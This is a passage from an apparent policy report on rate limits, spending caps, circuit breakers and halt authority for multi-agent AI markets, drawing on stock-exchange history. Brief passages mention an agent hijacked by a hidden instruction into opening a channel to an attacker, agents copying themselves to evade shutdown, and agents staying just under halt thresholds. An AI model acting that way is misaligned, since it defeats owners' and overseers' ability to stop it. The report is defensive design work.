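| 6,000 | 2.1% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.63% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spares about 85% of the suppressed routes but loses more than half of the reduction in updates. Pelsser and colleagues still advised manufacturers to keep the default of 2,000, because networks might depend on it. More than 20 years after its invention, damping still had a default that experts on it considered too aggressive.

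A freight exchange could make the same mistake by suspending any agent that cancelled three bookings in an hour. If late confirmations in the storm made each one cancel five duplicates, the rule would suspend all 200 agents. On ordinary days it would mostly catch agents that contact many carriers. A hostile company might provoke cancellations to get a rival suspended, much as attackers can fake flapping to make routers ignore a victim's routes.

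Pelsser and colleagues suggest a test mode in which a router calculates penalties without applying them. The exchange could do the same in its first months and record which agents each proposed limit would have stopped. This wouldn't show how agents behave in a crisis, but it would reveal limits that penalize healthy agents. The shared limit depends only on capacity, so it could protect the exchange in the meantime.

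### Delays between decision and effect

Rate limits control how often agents act, and delays control how soon their actions take effect. Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays for markets in which agents might destabilise prices. In their example, one seller cuts its price slightly and many shopping agents switch to it. The seller raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same. If every switch took ten minutes to take effect, the agents could change sellers at most six times an hour, and people would have time to intervene.

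A delay can also make matters worse if it hides agents' decisions from each other. Suppose a carrier has 50 spare trucks and 200 agents each choose one during the same ten minutes. When the bookings take effect, 150 fail, and those agents all turn to the next carrier at once. If the exchange showed pending bookings, agents could see after the fiftieth that no trucks were left. A fixed delay also doesn't spread the bookings out, so it needs jitter, a random variation in its length.

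In an emergency, a delay can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Suppose a hospital needs a delivery to leave within 95 minutes, and a contract carrier takes 90 minutes to send a truck. A ten-minute delay on the booking would make the truck too late. The delay should apply only to the final commitment. If two agents exchange five messages before they agree, delaying each message by a minute turns a ten-second negotiation into one that takes more than five minutes.

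The exchange could exempt cancellations from the delay, since they reduce what a company has at stake. It could also exempt small bookings for loads that leave soon, but companies might then split large orders to avoid the delay, so the exchange would have to add up each company's recent bookings.

### Caps on spending

Limits on requests don't prevent a single expensive mistake, so agents that can pay also need a spending cap. Payment companies have begun building ways to tell agents apart from people. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase, and Visa and Stripe introduced comparable services around the same time, as Reid and colleagues report. A payment network that recognises agents could in principle cap their combined spending, but it would have to add that cap separately.

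For agents on the open internet, Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast an agent acts, the total resources it consumes and how often it uses its tools. They concede that choosing the thresholds is difficult. Individual spending caps add up across agents, as request caps do. If each of the 200 freight agents may spend €5,000 a day, together they can commit €1 million in the first minute. A token bucket that counts euros could allow each agent €1,000 at once and €500 an hour after that, which would limit their combined spending in the first minute to about €200,000.

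A cap also must be current when the agent commits the money. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before the final commitment, and that the marketplace could add a cooling-off period in which the owner can still stop the deal.

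## Setting a circuit breaker's trigger, length and reopening

Unlike a rate limit, a circuit breaker restricts agents only when there are visible signs of trouble. Its designers have to choose what it measures, what threshold triggers it, whether it responds in stages, how long a halt lasts and how activity resumes. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from stock and futures exchanges, which have made and revised them since 1988.

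### What to measure

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. During this flash crash, a circuit breaker at the CME tripped but the market-wide breaker for shares didn't, because they measured different things.

CME's breaker protected the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Traders often leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When buyers are scarce, one stop order can push the price low enough to trigger the next, starting a chain. CME's chief executive described such a chain to regulators in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010). Within a second, sellers took the price from just under 1,070 points to 1,062. A stop order for 150 contracts then pushed it to 1,060.25 and set off more stops, which took it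 to 1,059. There, another order for 150 contracts pushed it to 1,056, where there were more stop orders. The fall from 1,062 to 1,056 took five milliseconds.

CME's software checks whether a chain of stop orders would move the price by more than a set distance, which for the E-mini was six points, or about half a per cent. It detected such a chain and paused E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, the exchange refused market orders and matched no trades, but traders could still enter, change and cancel other orders. The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

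CME Group credits the pause with the recovery, though it is judging its own product. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the regulators' joint investigation also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew after the pause. Nobody can know what would have happened without it, but the timing supports CME's claim. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, partly because exchanges halted trading at different times. More than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover, Accenture's shares sold for one cent.

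The market-wide breaker measured how far the Dow had fallen since the previous day's close. It required a fall of 10%, or 20% after 2:30 p.m., and the crash began at 2:32. A lower threshold would have triggered the breaker, but one that measures the day's fall can't use a threshold close to half a per cent without halting trading on ordinary days. CME's breaker could use a threshold that low because it measured a chain reaction, which is rare on ordinary days.

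In an interview with Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, similarly concludes that a breaker based on price alone is probably a poor design. He thinks regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading.

For the freight exchange, the nearest equivalent of a chain of stop orders is a chain of retries. In the storm, the number of unanswered requests rises after the first minute if each failure leads to three retries, and falls if it leads to two. A breaker that trips only when the number is both high and rising would halt the exchange in the first case but not the second, though it would need an extra minute to tell the two cases apart. South Korea's stock exchange has a similar delay. Its main share index must stay at least 8% down for more than a minute before trading stops, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers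 circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

Designers also have to decide how broad a measure the trigger should use. The US exchanges considered replacing the S&P 500 as their trigger with a single traded product such as the E-mini. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) rejected the idea, because a brief shortage of buyers for one product could halt the whole market. Likewise, the freight exchange should count unanswered requests across all carriers, so that those to one popular carrier can't halt the whole exchange.

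A broad measure can mislead when other safeguards distort it. Donohue warned that if separate breakers halt individual shares, the index may no longer reflect the market's true value. On the freight exchange, suspending the 20 busiest agents would remove their failed requests from the count and make the exchange look healthier than it is.

### Setting the threshold

The Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The presidential commission that investigated the crash wanted exchanges to design halts in advance instead of relying on what it called "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges have since changed the thresholds for these halts several times.

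| Rule | Thresholds | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow falls 250 or 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | Never tripped |
| January 1997 | Dow falls 350 or 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | Tripped twice on 27 October 1997 |
| April 1998 | Dow falls 10%, 20% or 30% | Did not trip in the flash crash |
| 2012 | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | First threshold tripped four times in March 2020 |

The early rules set their triggers in points, so they became stricter as share prices rose. In January 1997, 350 points was 5.4% of the Dow, but by October it was 4.5%. The Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. The freight exchange could make the same mistake by fixing its threshold at 1,000 unanswered requests. That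 is half of its present capacity per minute, but would be only a tenth if it expanded to 10,000 requests a minute.

The exchanges raised the thresholds after the 1997 halts seemed unnecessary and lowered them after the flash crash failed to trip them. The Working Group describes the present levels as, in effect, splitting the difference. A designer without incident data can't copy this compromise, because it depends on how earlier thresholds performed. Chen told Vereckey that regulators had relied largely on intuition and trial and error.

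The 2012 levels first mattered in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic caused four halts of 15 minutes each.

| Date | Halt began (New York time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and had apparently calmed the market without doing harm. All 9,000-plus shares stopped trading promptly, every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end, and prices then became less volatile. The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from firms such as BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley, so the people who ran and used the breaker were assessing it.

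Their evidence is strong on whether the machinery functioned but much weaker on whether the market needed to stop. Share prices fell further after every halt, but the pandemic was a good reason for them to fall, so this doesn't count against the breaker. Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the threshold and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts, but nobody can rerun those four days without a breaker to check.

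### The magnet effect

China's stock market circuit breaker worked much worse. In January 2016, after a turbulent year, regulators introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) recounts that both thresholds tripped on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. After the halt, the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% in only seven minutes. Both thresholds tripped again on 7 January, and the market closed half an hour after opening, including the halt. Regulators suspended the rule that day.

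The breaker may have helped cause the falls that tripped it. Under the magnet effect, people who expect a halt rush to act before it, which brings the halt closer. Chen, Petukhov and Wang modelled how this could happen even among investors who don't panic, and the *Journal of Finance* published a developed version by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024).

The model has two groups of investors who disagree about a company's prospects. Without a breaker, the share price is the average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If the optimists value the share at 100 and own 90% of the wealth, and the pessimists value it at 90, the price is 99. The optimists often borrow to hold more shares, which is safe enough as long as they can sell when bad news arrives.

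Optimists who borrowed to buy shares can't sell during a halt and might be unable to repay their loans, so they have to sell those shares before trading stops. Only the pessimists can buy them, so the price at the halt has to fall to 90, however little of the wealth the pessimists own. If the two groups were equally wealthy, the price without a breaker would be 95, and the halt would lower it by only five. The drop is larger when pessimists own less of the wealth, because the price without a breaker would be higher.

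Optimists who foresee this start selling earlier. When the price is far from the threshold, the breaker makes almost no difference to the chance of reaching it. When the price is nearer, the selling makes it more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without a breaker. Very close to the threshold, the difference disappears again because the price would almost certainly have crossed it anyway.

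This model leaves out the confusion and missing information that a halt is supposed to fix, so it shows a breaker's drawbacks better than its benefits. In the 2024 version, a breaker can leave investors better off if much of their trading is irrational speculation, but worse off if they mainly trade to share risk.

To test the model, Chen and his co-authors examined E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, further falls became more likely and trading increased, as the model predicts. But markets often become more volatile as they fall, even without a breaker, so it is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused.

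*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, by the World Federation of Exchanges, reports the opposite behaviour around the March 2020 halts, with traders tending to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt and conditions generally improving afterwards. The federation represents exchanges, many of which operate breakers, while Chen and his co-authors are academics. A plausible reason for holding back, suggested by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, is that sellers who know a halt would leave them stuck may avoid placing the orders that would cause it.

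The Working Group also concluded that there was no magnet effect at the 7% and 13% triggers. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. These two cases are weak evidence, because a magnet effect would make a halt more likely but not certain. In the previous seven years, the index had never fallen as much as 6% in a day. It did so on five days in March 2020, and four of those days had a halt.

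March 2020 is a poor test of whether traders rush to trade or hold back as a halt nears. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had little time to do either. Only the 18 March halt followed a slide of a couple of hours.

University researchers have found more support for the effect. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) concluded that the 2016 halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that had their own daily price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of these ceilings grew six-fold when the market index came within 3% of the market-wide breaker, suggesting that one safeguard can strengthen the pull of another.

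The effect is probably real but depends on how tight the threshold is. Chen told Vereckey that China's market is naturally more volatile than the American one and needed a wider threshold, but its regulators chose a tighter one. A threshold that is wide enough now may not stay so as markets change. South Korea's is 8%, yet the halt on 6 November was the country's tenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

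Freight agents could create a magnet effect too. Suppose they know the exchange halts at 1,200 unanswered requests a minute, and 900 are already going unanswered. If each of the 200 agents brings forward two bookings to be safe, the overloaded exchange can't answer any of the extra 400, and the count reaches 1,300. In the model by Chen and his co-authors, investors sell early because a halt would trap them. The exchange can therefore reduce the incentive to rush by continuing to accept cancellations and urgent bookings during a halt.

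### Choosing a threshold without incident data

Suppose the freight exchange is considering a halt at 600, 1,200 or 2,400 unanswered requests a minute. Once an overload passes 600, it keeps growing if each failure leads to three retries. If each failure leads to two, it keeps growing once it passes 1,200. A trigger of 2,400 allows a wide margin for overloads that clear by themselves.

A false trip that halts the exchange costs €50,000 in delayed freight, and an unchecked crisis costs €20 million. A low threshold halts the exchange needlessly about once a month. A high one rarely does, but many crises would do their damage before they reached it. The yearly cost of each threshold is

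€50,000 × false halts a year + €20 million × chance of a crisis that year × share of crises missed

For simplicity, this treats a crisis that the breaker catches as costing nothing.

| Threshold | False halts a year | Crises missed | Yearly cost at a 0.5% chance of crisis | At 5% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (600) | 12 | 5% | €605,000 | €650,000 | €850,000 |
| Middle (1,200) | 2 | 20% | €120,000 | €300,000 | €1,100,000 |
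| High (2,400) | 0.2 | 60% | €70,000 | €610,000 | €3,010,000 |

If p is the yearly chance of a crisis, the low threshold costs €600,000 + €1 million × p, the middle one €100,000 + €4 million × p and the high one €10,000 + €12 million × p. The middle threshold is the cheapest when p is between about 1.1% and 16.7%, which means a crisis between once in 89 years and once in six years. The high threshold is cheapest below that range, and the low one is cheapest above it.

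The designers can't get an exact probability, but they only have to agree that the true figure probably lies in that range. An engineer who expects a crisis every 10 years and a colleague who expects one every 50 would choose the same threshold.

The miss rates are guesses as well. If the middle threshold missed 40% of crises instead of 20%, it would be the cheapest only for annual crisis probabilities between 2.25% and about 7.1%, or from once in 44 years to once in 14. The two engineers would then no longer agree, because the one who expects a crisis every ten years would want the low threshold and the one who expects it every 50 would want the high one. If the middle threshold missed more than about 52%, it would not be the cheapest at any probability. The designers should therefore focus on measuring the middle threshold's miss rate in simulated crises, because the result could change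 their decision.

The exchange could estimate the number of false halts by running the breaker for some months in the test mode suggested for rate limits, counting trips without halting anyone. If there is a magnet effect, this count will be too low, because agents have no reason to rush ahead of a breaker that can't stop them. Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn that data from before a breaker exists can lead designers to set it too tight. If real false halts were twice as frequent at every threshold, the middle threshold would be the cheapest between 2.25% and about 33%. Designers who are unsure whether to expect a magnet effect should therefore lean towards a higher threshold.

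### Graded levels

If a circuit breaker has only one threshold, designers must choose between triggering it early and triggering it rarely. With several thresholds, the breaker can respond mildly to early signs of trouble and impose a full halt only at a later threshold.

The freight exchange might limit every agent to eight requests a minute once 600 go unanswered, and halt only at 1,200. In the storm with three new tries per failure, 800 requests fail in the first minute, so the limit takes effect. The agents would otherwise send 3,200 requests in the second minute, but the limit lets them send only 1,600, and the exchange can answer all of those. If the agents' software holds back the rest, they catch up by the end of the fourth minute without a halt.

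A needless slowdown also costs less than a needless halt. At €5,000 each, 12 needless slowdowns a year would cost €60,000, compared with €600,000 for 12 needless halts. If a slowdown stopped as many crises as a halt at the same threshold, it would be cheaper than the middle threshold at any probability of a crisis. Simulations could test whether it would stop as many.

The levels must be far enough apart for the first response to work. China's were two percentage points apart. The US levels in October 1997 were 200 Dow points apart, or less than three percentage points, and the Dow reached the second within 24 minutes of reopening. In both cases the second level closed the market for the day, which gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. The Working Group reports the view that setting the two levels so close together and the threat of closure may have added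 to the selling in 1997. The US now has three levels, six and seven percentage points apart, and only the third closes the market. In March 2020, prices fell after each halt but never reached the second level.

South Korea's exchange has a milder first stage, called a sidecar, which temporarily restricts trading by computer programs when futures prices move sharply. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counted 43 sidecars on the main market by late July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. Industry officials doubted their value because prices had often kept falling until the full breaker tripped. But the exchange used the full breaker only ten times between January and early November, so most sidecars didn't lead to a halt. The sidecars may have helped steady the market, or it may have steadied by itself. Their frequency still suggests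 that the sidecar's threshold no longer marks an emergency.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a circuit breaker with several stages for a market where AI agents trade with each other, partly closed off from the real economy. The breaker would respond to volatility and other signs of risk to the whole system, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents seizing an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular agents or parts of the market. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity.

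The proposal doesn't specify how fast transactions must rise to trigger the breaker, how far apart the stages should be, how long each should last or which activity counts as essential. The lack of a definition of essential activity could matter most in a crisis, when every owner would call their own agent essential. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures they discuss are still undeveloped.

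They do expect that capable agents would keep their activity just below a fixed threshold, so they want triggers that change and that the agents don't know. US exchanges, by contrast, publish the exact index levels that would trigger a halt every morning. A secret threshold gives agents no precise point to stay under or rush towards. But agents that have experienced a few halts can estimate it, and cautious ones may leave even earlier if they think a halt could come at any time. The freight exchange could publish what each stage does and keep only the exact trigger secret, so that companies can prepare for a halt without knowing when it will come.

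### How long a halt should last

The first US breaker closed the market for one hour, or two hours after a larger fall. The exchanges halved these times in 1996, because better technology let them handle a rush of orders faster, and changed them to 15 minutes in 2012. CME's pause lasts 5 to 20 seconds, depending on the product. South Korea's exchange stops trading for 20 minutes.

A halt has to last long enough for whoever is supposed to use it. Five seconds was enough in 2010 because trading programs could enter new orders in that time, though a person could barely have read the notice. The 15-minute halts give people time to find out what has happened and decide whether they still want to sell.

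Since freight agents normally send one request every 15 seconds, two-thirds of them would send nothing during a five-second pause and might not notice it. A one-minute pause would let every agent receive a notice and drop its outdated retries. The help desk will need longer if it has to find the cause of an overload, so the exchange could extend the pause in five-minute steps.

Longer halts also make the restart harder, because ordinary requests pile up. The exchange needs 40 seconds to catch up for each minute it is halted, so it takes more than three minutes to recover from a five-minute halt and ten to recover from a 15-minute one. These times exclude the effect of any bookings that agents make early because they fear another halt.

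### Reopening

If an exchange simply resumes trading after a halt, the fastest traders set the first prices, and a few large orders can start another fall. Most stock exchanges therefore reopen with an auction, which takes ten minutes in South Korea. They collect orders for some minutes and then execute them together at a single price that matches as many buyers and sellers as possible.

An auction may still produce a price far from the last one before the halt. In March 2020, some US exchanges limited how far the price could move and extended the auction if it went further. The Working Group compared exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a share) with and without this rule. Those with it were less likely to be paused again in the next half hour. The two groups traded on different exchanges, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Nasdaq has since adopted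 a similar rule.

Exchanges can also reopen one part of the market first. During a 15-minute halt in share trading, CME now resumes trading in S&P 500 futures after ten minutes. Investors then have five minutes to see what others are willing to pay before share trading resumes. CME made this change in October 2020 because the exchanges' experts had recommended it after the March halts.

Trading can be unstable even after a well-run reopening. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after the 2020 halts. But investors also bought more of the hardest-hit shares, and the study concluded that the halts had helped to stabilise the market. The World Federation of Exchanges found that firms which normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt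 than after a halt in a single share. Designers should therefore expect some participants they rely on to be missing when activity resumes.

The freight exchange could reopen with the same kind of auction. During the last minute of the halt, each agent would submit one list of the trucks it needs, instead of asking two carriers about each of its five loads. The exchange would receive 200 lists instead of 2,000 requests and could match all the loads with trucks at once. No agent would gain by being fastest, and none would end up with two trucks for one load. After the auction, the limit of eight requests a minute could stay in force until the exchange had answered every request for ten minutes in a row.

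The exchange also needs a rule to keep the breaker from tripping again immediately. Without one, a market that reopens just below the threshold could stop and start repeatedly. US exchanges allow only one halt a day at each of the first two levels, and none at these levels in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. If a second overload came within the hour, the freight exchange might return to the slowdown and halt again only at 2,400 unanswered requests.

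Finally, designers must decide whether a halt ends at a fixed time or only after someone has found the cause. Under the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, the market would resume full operation once overseers had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This makes sense if an agent has been hijacked and might attack again. But in the flash crash, the E-mini reopened after five seconds, while regulators took almost five months to publish their full account. The freight exchange could reopen at a fixed time by default, and require a diagnosis first only if the same symptoms return or there are signs of an attack.

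## Deciding who may halt agents that belong to different owners

The freight exchange's circuit breaker works only if the ten companies have agreed to obey it. Otherwise, each company can stop only its own 20 agents, and it has a good reason to keep them running.

If one company kept its agents silent from the start of the storm, the exchange would receive 2,520 requests in the first minute instead of 2,800, and leave 520 unanswered instead of 800. Even with three new tries per failure, the overload would clear in the third minute. But that company's 100 loads would wait while its nine rivals took the trucks, so each company would prefer another one to stop. If nobody stopped until the second minute, two companies would have to stay silent to clear the overload.

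Someone must have the means and the right to halt the agents, and must answer for failing to do so. Who that can be depends on how much governance the agents' owners share. Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 study for the Australian AI Safety Institute, distinguish three tiers: one organisation that governs every agent, several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority.

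### Who can stop what

An organisation that governs every agent can in principle stop them all, but an agent may have started other agents that can carry on after it stops. Reid and colleagues want the shutdown signal to pass down the whole chain. They also want each agent to have a limited lifespan, so that it eventually stops even if the signal never arrives.

A company may also wrongly believe that it controls every agent in the system. If a customer or supplier starts answering through its own agent, the system contains an agent that the company can't switch off.

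The freight exchange belongs to the middle tier, which Reid and colleagues call federated governance. Each company can stop its own agents. The exchange can slow the traffic between agents, pause all of it, or suspend a single agent, but it has no access to the companies' computers, so a suspended agent keeps running and may ring carriers directly.

Agents can also leave the shared platform without their owners' knowledge. The security company Zenity Labs showed that a hidden instruction could make an agent open a new chat channel to an attacker. A halt on the exchange wouldn't stop that conversation. Companies can reduce this risk by letting their agents connect only to services on an approved list. Their agreement with the exchange could also require them to stop their agents on every channel within a minute of a halt notice.

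A halt prevents new commitments but leaves existing ones in force, and nobody in this tier can reverse a completed deal alone. Once a carrier has accepted a booking and sent a truck, the freight company needs the carrier's consent or a ruling under the exchange's dispute procedure to cancel it.

In open environments, no party can force all the agents to shut down. A company can stop its own agents and refuse to deal with suspicious outside agents. A platform can suspend accounts, and the operator of a public directory of software tools can withdraw a compromised tool. But no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through several platforms and directories.

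It may be unclear whom to contact to halt an agent. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. In the extreme case, an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. Reid and colleagues place this at the edge of what a company can control. A company's main protection is to limit the agent's spending and computing power beforehand, or to use a model that isn't capable of such behaviour.

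Expiring credentials could partly substitute for a central halt. Suppose agents deal only with partners that present a valid digital credential, and each credential lasts an hour. An issuer that stopped renewing an agent's credential would shut that agent out within the hour, without having to find it or warn its partners. But Reid and colleagues note that short-lived credentials work poorly for long-running agents, and that there is no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials.

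Many of the other components exist separately. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, software directories can return to an earlier version, and computer emergency teams share warnings across organisations. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body had brought the operators together to combine them as of August 2026. It was also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt across several platforms. An operator that fears a lawsuit over the interruption has a reason to wait, much as the freight companies do.

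### When halts are out of step

If several operators can each halt part of a system, activity may move to the parts that remain open. US regulators suspected that this happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, because many venues trade the same shares at the same time.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, to give more buyers time to arrive, while other venues traded as normal. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), describes two opposing views of the effect. Sell orders seeking immediate execution may have gone to other venues, where fewer buyers were waiting, and pushed prices down further, or the slowdown may have attracted buyers to the NYSE who absorbed some of the selling.

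Another rule raised a similar problem by letting an exchange stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly failed to respond within one second. Shortly before 2:40 p.m., two exchanges did this to NYSE Arca, the NYSE's sister exchange and the main market for exchange-traded funds. That may have protected their own customers from delays, but some observers thought it also cut sellers off from buyers. Exchange-traded funds made up about 70% of the securities whose trades the exchanges later cancelled after price falls of 60% or more.

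Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes the SEC's chair as saying at the time that differing rules had "exacerbated" the disruption. The regulators' final report, published that September, focused instead on a large automated sale of E-mini futures and the withdrawal of other traders, and did not present the NYSE's slowdown as a main cause. The case that the mismatch in rules deepened the crash is therefore weaker than the early statements suggested. But the report did describe another kind of uncoordinated halt. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and some of those firms then stayed out of the market, which left fewer buyers.

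Regulators removed the mismatch without waiting for proof that it had done harm. By June 2010, the SEC had approved a rule that let a share's primary listing exchange call a pause if the price moved 10% or more, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2010). One exchange then decided when to halt each share. A system of price limits common to all US exchanges later replaced these pauses. The NYSE had to give up its own mechanism, which it still considered beneficial, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*. Common rules can thus force a market to drop a safeguard that works well locally, and they make it harder to find out which design is best.

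Share and futures markets also had different limits on price falls in March 2020. Overnight, the price of E-mini futures could fall by no more than 5%, while shares halted only after a fall of 7%. The futures reached their limit before three of the four share halts that month. Futures prices normally help investors judge where shares will open, but investors can't tell from a price stuck at −5% whether to expect −6% or −12%.

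The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group describes two ways to align the share and futures markets. One was to lower the share threshold to 5%, which the Working Group opposed because earlier thresholds had proved too low. The other was to raise the overnight limit for futures to 7%, which CME did. CME and CBOT, two futures exchanges in the same corporate group, filed the change, and it took effect for trading on 12 October 2020.

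The new limit still lets trading continue at permitted prices. As an earlier warning stage, trading pauses for two minutes if a contract moves more than 3.5% within an hour overnight, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. Aligning the limits doesn't fully solve the problem, because a futures price that can't fall more than 7% can't reflect a 12% fall like the one shares suffered on 16 March. The working group also didn't show that the old mismatch had made the falls worse.

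The freight companies would face the same difficulty if they could use a second exchange. Suppose it can also handle 2,000 requests a minute and already receives 1,500. When the first exchange halts, its agents send their normal 800 requests a minute to the second, which now receives 2,300 and leaves 300 unanswered. With three new tries per failure, it receives 3,200 requests in the next minute and 5,900 in the one after, so the halt has moved the crisis to an exchange that was working well.

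Halting both exchanges would prevent this, but it would also stop companies that had nothing to do with the problem. Under a narrower agreement, the second exchange would accept no more than 500 diverted requests a minute while the first is closed, taking urgent loads first. The exchanges would have to notify each other automatically, because a delay of even a minute would let the overload begin.

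### Legal duties to be able to stop

Financial law has long required firms to be able to stop their trading programs. The SEC's 2010 market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or let clients do so through them, to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a client who writes a faulty program can't switch them off.

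A duty to have controls doesn't guarantee that they will work. In 2012, when the rule was already in force, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill function", which lets it immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. A companion regulation requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders in certain cases, for example when the member is technically unable to do so. The firm and the venue can stop the same orders, so one can act if the other fails. Neither can use the kill function to undo a completed trade.

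These rules would suit the freight exchange well. Each company would need a single command that withdrew all its pending requests on every exchange, and the exchange would need a similar command to withdraw any one company's pending requests. Every request would carry the names of the agent and the company responsible. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity, since twenty copies of the same agent may need different treatment.

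The law on AI is less specific about agents that deal with each other. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure and bring them to a safe state. Organisations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. These duties probably wouldn't cover an ordinary freight agent, because high-risk uses are ones such as hiring and credit scoring. They also apply to one system and the people responsible for it, and give no one the right to stop a group of agents with different owners. The Act originally set the duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses.

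Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to have procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline and limiting the damage it can do. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative in February 2026 on standards for agent security, identity and communication. The initiative supports voluntary standards developed with industry and doesn't create a legal duty to be able to stop an agent.

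For now, companies that share a platform have to settle by contract who may halt their agents. The contract should also cover liability. If the exchange had to compensate the companies for needless halts but not for a crisis it failed to stop, it would set the threshold for halting trading too high. The contract could protect the exchange from claims when it follows the agreed trigger, and make it liable when it ignores the trigger or halts trading for another reason.

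### The danger of a central power to halt

Critics of a central halt can object that it is a single point of failure. If it breaks down, companies that relied on it may have no other protection, and if someone misuses it, every company's agents stop at once.

An attacker might be able to trigger a halt without breaking into the freight exchange. Sixty agents registered under false names, each sending the individual limit of 40 requests a minute, would add 2,400 requests a minute to normal traffic. That would leave 1,200 unanswered and trip the breaker. The exchange's operator might also abuse its power, for instance by declaring an emergency when a large customer threatened to leave. Reid and colleagues expect agents in open environments to be able to attack the systems that are supposed to verify them, and a shared halt would be an obvious target.

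Narrowing the scope of a halt limits the harm someone could do by seizing it. The freight exchange's halt would leave cancellations and urgent bookings open and give the operator no control over the companies' own software. Someone who seized it could delay freight but couldn't cancel a booking or send a truck to the wrong place. However, the operator also couldn't use it to stop a dangerous agent from acting outside the exchange.

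Automatic expiry, which US share halts already have, limits the damage further. If a freight halt lasted five minutes and could occur at most once an hour, an attacker who fully controlled the halt could close the exchange for no more than two hours a day. The software that enforces the expiry must be separate from the software that starts the halt, or the attacker could change both.

Several parties can also share the authority to halt agents, although this may make the halt slower. Suppose the exchange, the carriers and the freight companies each appoint a duty officer, and each officer responds within a minute 90% of the time. If any one of them can start a halt, at least one will respond within a minute 99.9% of the time. If two must agree, the figure is 97.2%, and if all three must, it is 72.9%.

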